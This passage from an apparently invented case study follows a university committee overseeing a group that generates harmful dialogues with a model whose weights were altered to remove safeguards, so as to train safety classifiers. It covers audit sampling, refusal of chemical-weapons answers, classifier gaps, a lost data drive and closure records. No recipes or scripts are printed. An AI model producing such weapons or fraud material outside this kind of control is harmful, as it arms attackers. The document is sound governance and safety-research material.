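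A sample of 300 is still good enough for the other two subjects. The outside reader finds nothing in the harassment sample that belongs in a higher tier. Up to 500 of the 50,000 harassment dialogues might belong there, perhaps because they read like workable blackmail notes, but a few hundred of those would do little damage. The fraud sample is also clean, so at most about 40 of the 4,000 fraud dialogues could be misplaced.

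For chemical weapons, even one complete procedure could be too many. The audit would also create a danger, because each dialogue the chemist reads could add to the expert-checked instructions the group holds.

The group then suggests screening every dialogue with an existing classifier before saving it. This is better than sampling, but if the model wrote 100 complete procedures and the classifier caught 95, five would still be saved. The group also could not measure the classifier's catch rate without testing it on complete procedures. Telling the model to leave out important steps has a similar weakness, since somebody would have to read the answers to check that the steps were missing.

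Sampling therefore cannot certify the most dangerous data, so limits on that data have to apply before the model writes anything. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes a similar shift towards reviewing dangerous laboratory research before the work begins.

### The decision on chemical weapons

The full committee meets on 8 April. Each member writes down their view before hearing anyone else's, as Greene and colleagues recommend, because otherwise the first or most senior speaker can influence the others.

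Their study gives a good reason for this care. They asked 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four student biology projects and say which of eight precautions each one needed. Two reviewers of the same project agreed, on average, on only about five of the eight. Eight reviewers assessed one of the projects, and two of them would have stopped it altogether. The researchers calculated that a random panel of five would have about a 24 per cent chance of including nobody who held that view. Real committees probably disagree less, since these reviewers worked alone and the researchers had chosen borderline projects. But a decision can still depend on who reviews the project, so the file should contain the reasons as well as the result.

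Six of the seven members vote to refuse the chemical-weapons answers because the group cannot show that the answers would be incomplete, has not compared its model with public ones on chemistry, and has not asked any organisation that already holds such material. The seventh member would have allowed 200 partial answers, few enough for a specialist to read every one. The members also record that view in the file, since the group might reasonably apply for something similar later.

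The committee's powers follow a biosafety model. Under UMass Dartmouth's *IBC Review Procedures*, an investigator whose project the committee rejects gets written reasons and has 30 days to appeal. As with human-subjects boards, no senior official can overturn the refusal.

The committee offers two alternatives with its refusal. The group can train the chemistry part of its system on requests alone. *HaloGuard 1.0* is a useful precedent because it judges only requests, and its forbidden subjects include harassment, fraud and chemical weapons. The committee allows 4,000 requests, which the group will write by hand or with an ordinary model. No request may contain part of a recipe, even in a question about what went wrong with it. At 15 seconds each, a specialist can read all 4,000 in about 17 hours, so nobody has to rely on a sample.

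The other alternative is to work with a developer or government body equipped for the subject. Anthropic already has such a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Agency staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy or medicine. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the partners tested the resulting classifier on more than 300 synthetic prompts, and that the agency checked whether its classifications were correct.

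This arrangement leaves the most sensitive judgements to people who already have the knowledge and security to make them, but it is harder for a university to set up. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* presents the work as a blueprint for other AI developers, but a chemical version would need a different agency. The invented group writes to two developers and a government institute. Both developers decline and the institute does not reply, so the group goes ahead with requests only.

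The finished system will therefore miss a dangerous chemistry answer when the request looks innocent. The committee requires the group to state this limitation in its paper.

### A request to add a subject

On 10 May the group asks to add 5,000 dialogues containing malicious code, and describes this as a small extension of the fraud approval. The group's classifier detects most scams but often misses those in which the criminal sends the victim a harmful file.

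The reviewer treats it as a new subject. Similarly, UMass Dartmouth sends a change such as a new hazardous agent back to the full committee but lets a single reviewer handle minor amendments. *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a published checklist for biologists, is meant to be repeated after an important change or an unexpected result, and before publication.

The reviewer first checks the log, which shows no runs on the new subject, so the fraud work can continue while the group answers the same questions as before. The reviewer's decision depends mostly on whether the code has to work. The group concedes that it doesn't, because the classifier reads conversations and never runs a file.

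The reviewer approves 500 dialogues that use harmless scripts in place of the malicious ones. The classifier might learn to recognise these stand-ins and miss real malicious scripts, so the group agrees to use many different stand-ins and to test the classifier on published examples of malicious code.

### A missing copy of the dataset

On 14 June a doctoral student leaves a bag on a train. It contains an encrypted drive holding the first 2,000 fraud dialogues, which the student was taking to a meeting at another campus. The student calls the incident contact within two hours.

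The contact stops the project's work and asks where the password is. The password is on a piece of paper in the same bag as the drive, so the encryption offers no protection. The list of copies shows that the drive held no weights and no other dataset. Changing the password on the group's remaining copies would not protect the lost one.

The reviewer tells the committee that afternoon and redoes the estimate of marginal risk as if a criminal had the drive. On the illustrative figures from the earlier fraud example, a leak of 2,000 unsorted scripts would cause an expected loss of:

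0.01 × 0.05 × $5,000,000 = $2,500

If specialists had picked out the convincing scripts, the figure would have been $300,000. The condition against ranking the dialogues has therefore limited the damage more than the encryption has.

The railway's lost-property office returns the bag four days later with the drive inside. Nobody can tell whether someone copied the drive, so the file records a possible leak rather than a false alarm. The group had planted a few unique dialogues in each copy, and someone will search for the ones on this drive for the next six months.

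Work resumes on 21 June under two new rules. The group may no longer put the dialogues on portable drives, and colleagues at the other campus must read them on the university's machine. The reviewer notes that the student reported the loss promptly, and recommends no penalty beyond retraining. A harsher response might lead the next student to delay reporting a loss.

### The closure record

The group finishes generating text at the end of June and submits its paper for review in early September. The reviewer compares the paper with the release plan and finds four complete fraud dialogues in an appendix, which the group replaces with short extracts. Duke University's *DURC/PEPP Risk Mitigation Plan (RMP)*, a template for dual-use biology, also provides for review of manuscripts by the institution before publication.

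At UMass Dartmouth, a study counts as open until the investigator files a closure report. The same rule applies here, and the reviewer checks the report before accepting it. The log lists 55,900 dialogues, but the three datasets contain 54,500. According to the group's notes, the other 1,400 were test runs on harassment that the group discarded. A technician from outside the group then searches every machine on the list of copies and finds the altered weights in an automatic backup that nobody had listed. The technician deletes them and adds the backup to the record.

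| Item | What the group produced or held | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | Three listed copies and one forgotten backup | All deleted, with a record of the original file and the changes kept |
| Harassment | 50,000 dialogues | Published with a content warning |
| Fraud | 4,000 dialogues, out of 50,000 requested | One encrypted copy stays with the university's data office, which will test other teams' classifiers on it |
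| Malicious code | 500 dialogues with harmless scripts | Same as fraud |
| Chemical weapons | 4,000 requests and no answers | Shared with other classifier teams on request |
| Classifiers | One for answers and one for chemistry requests | Published, with the gap in chemistry stated |
| Incident | One drive missing for four days | Searches continue until December |
| Refused work | 50,000 chemical-weapons answers | Reasons and the minority view stay in the file |

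The reviewer signs the record on 30 September. The university keeps this file for at least three years after the project ends, as UMass Dartmouth does with its committee's records. On the day that period ends, the data office will destroy the key to the fraud dialogues, unless the searches have found a leak that someone is still investigating.
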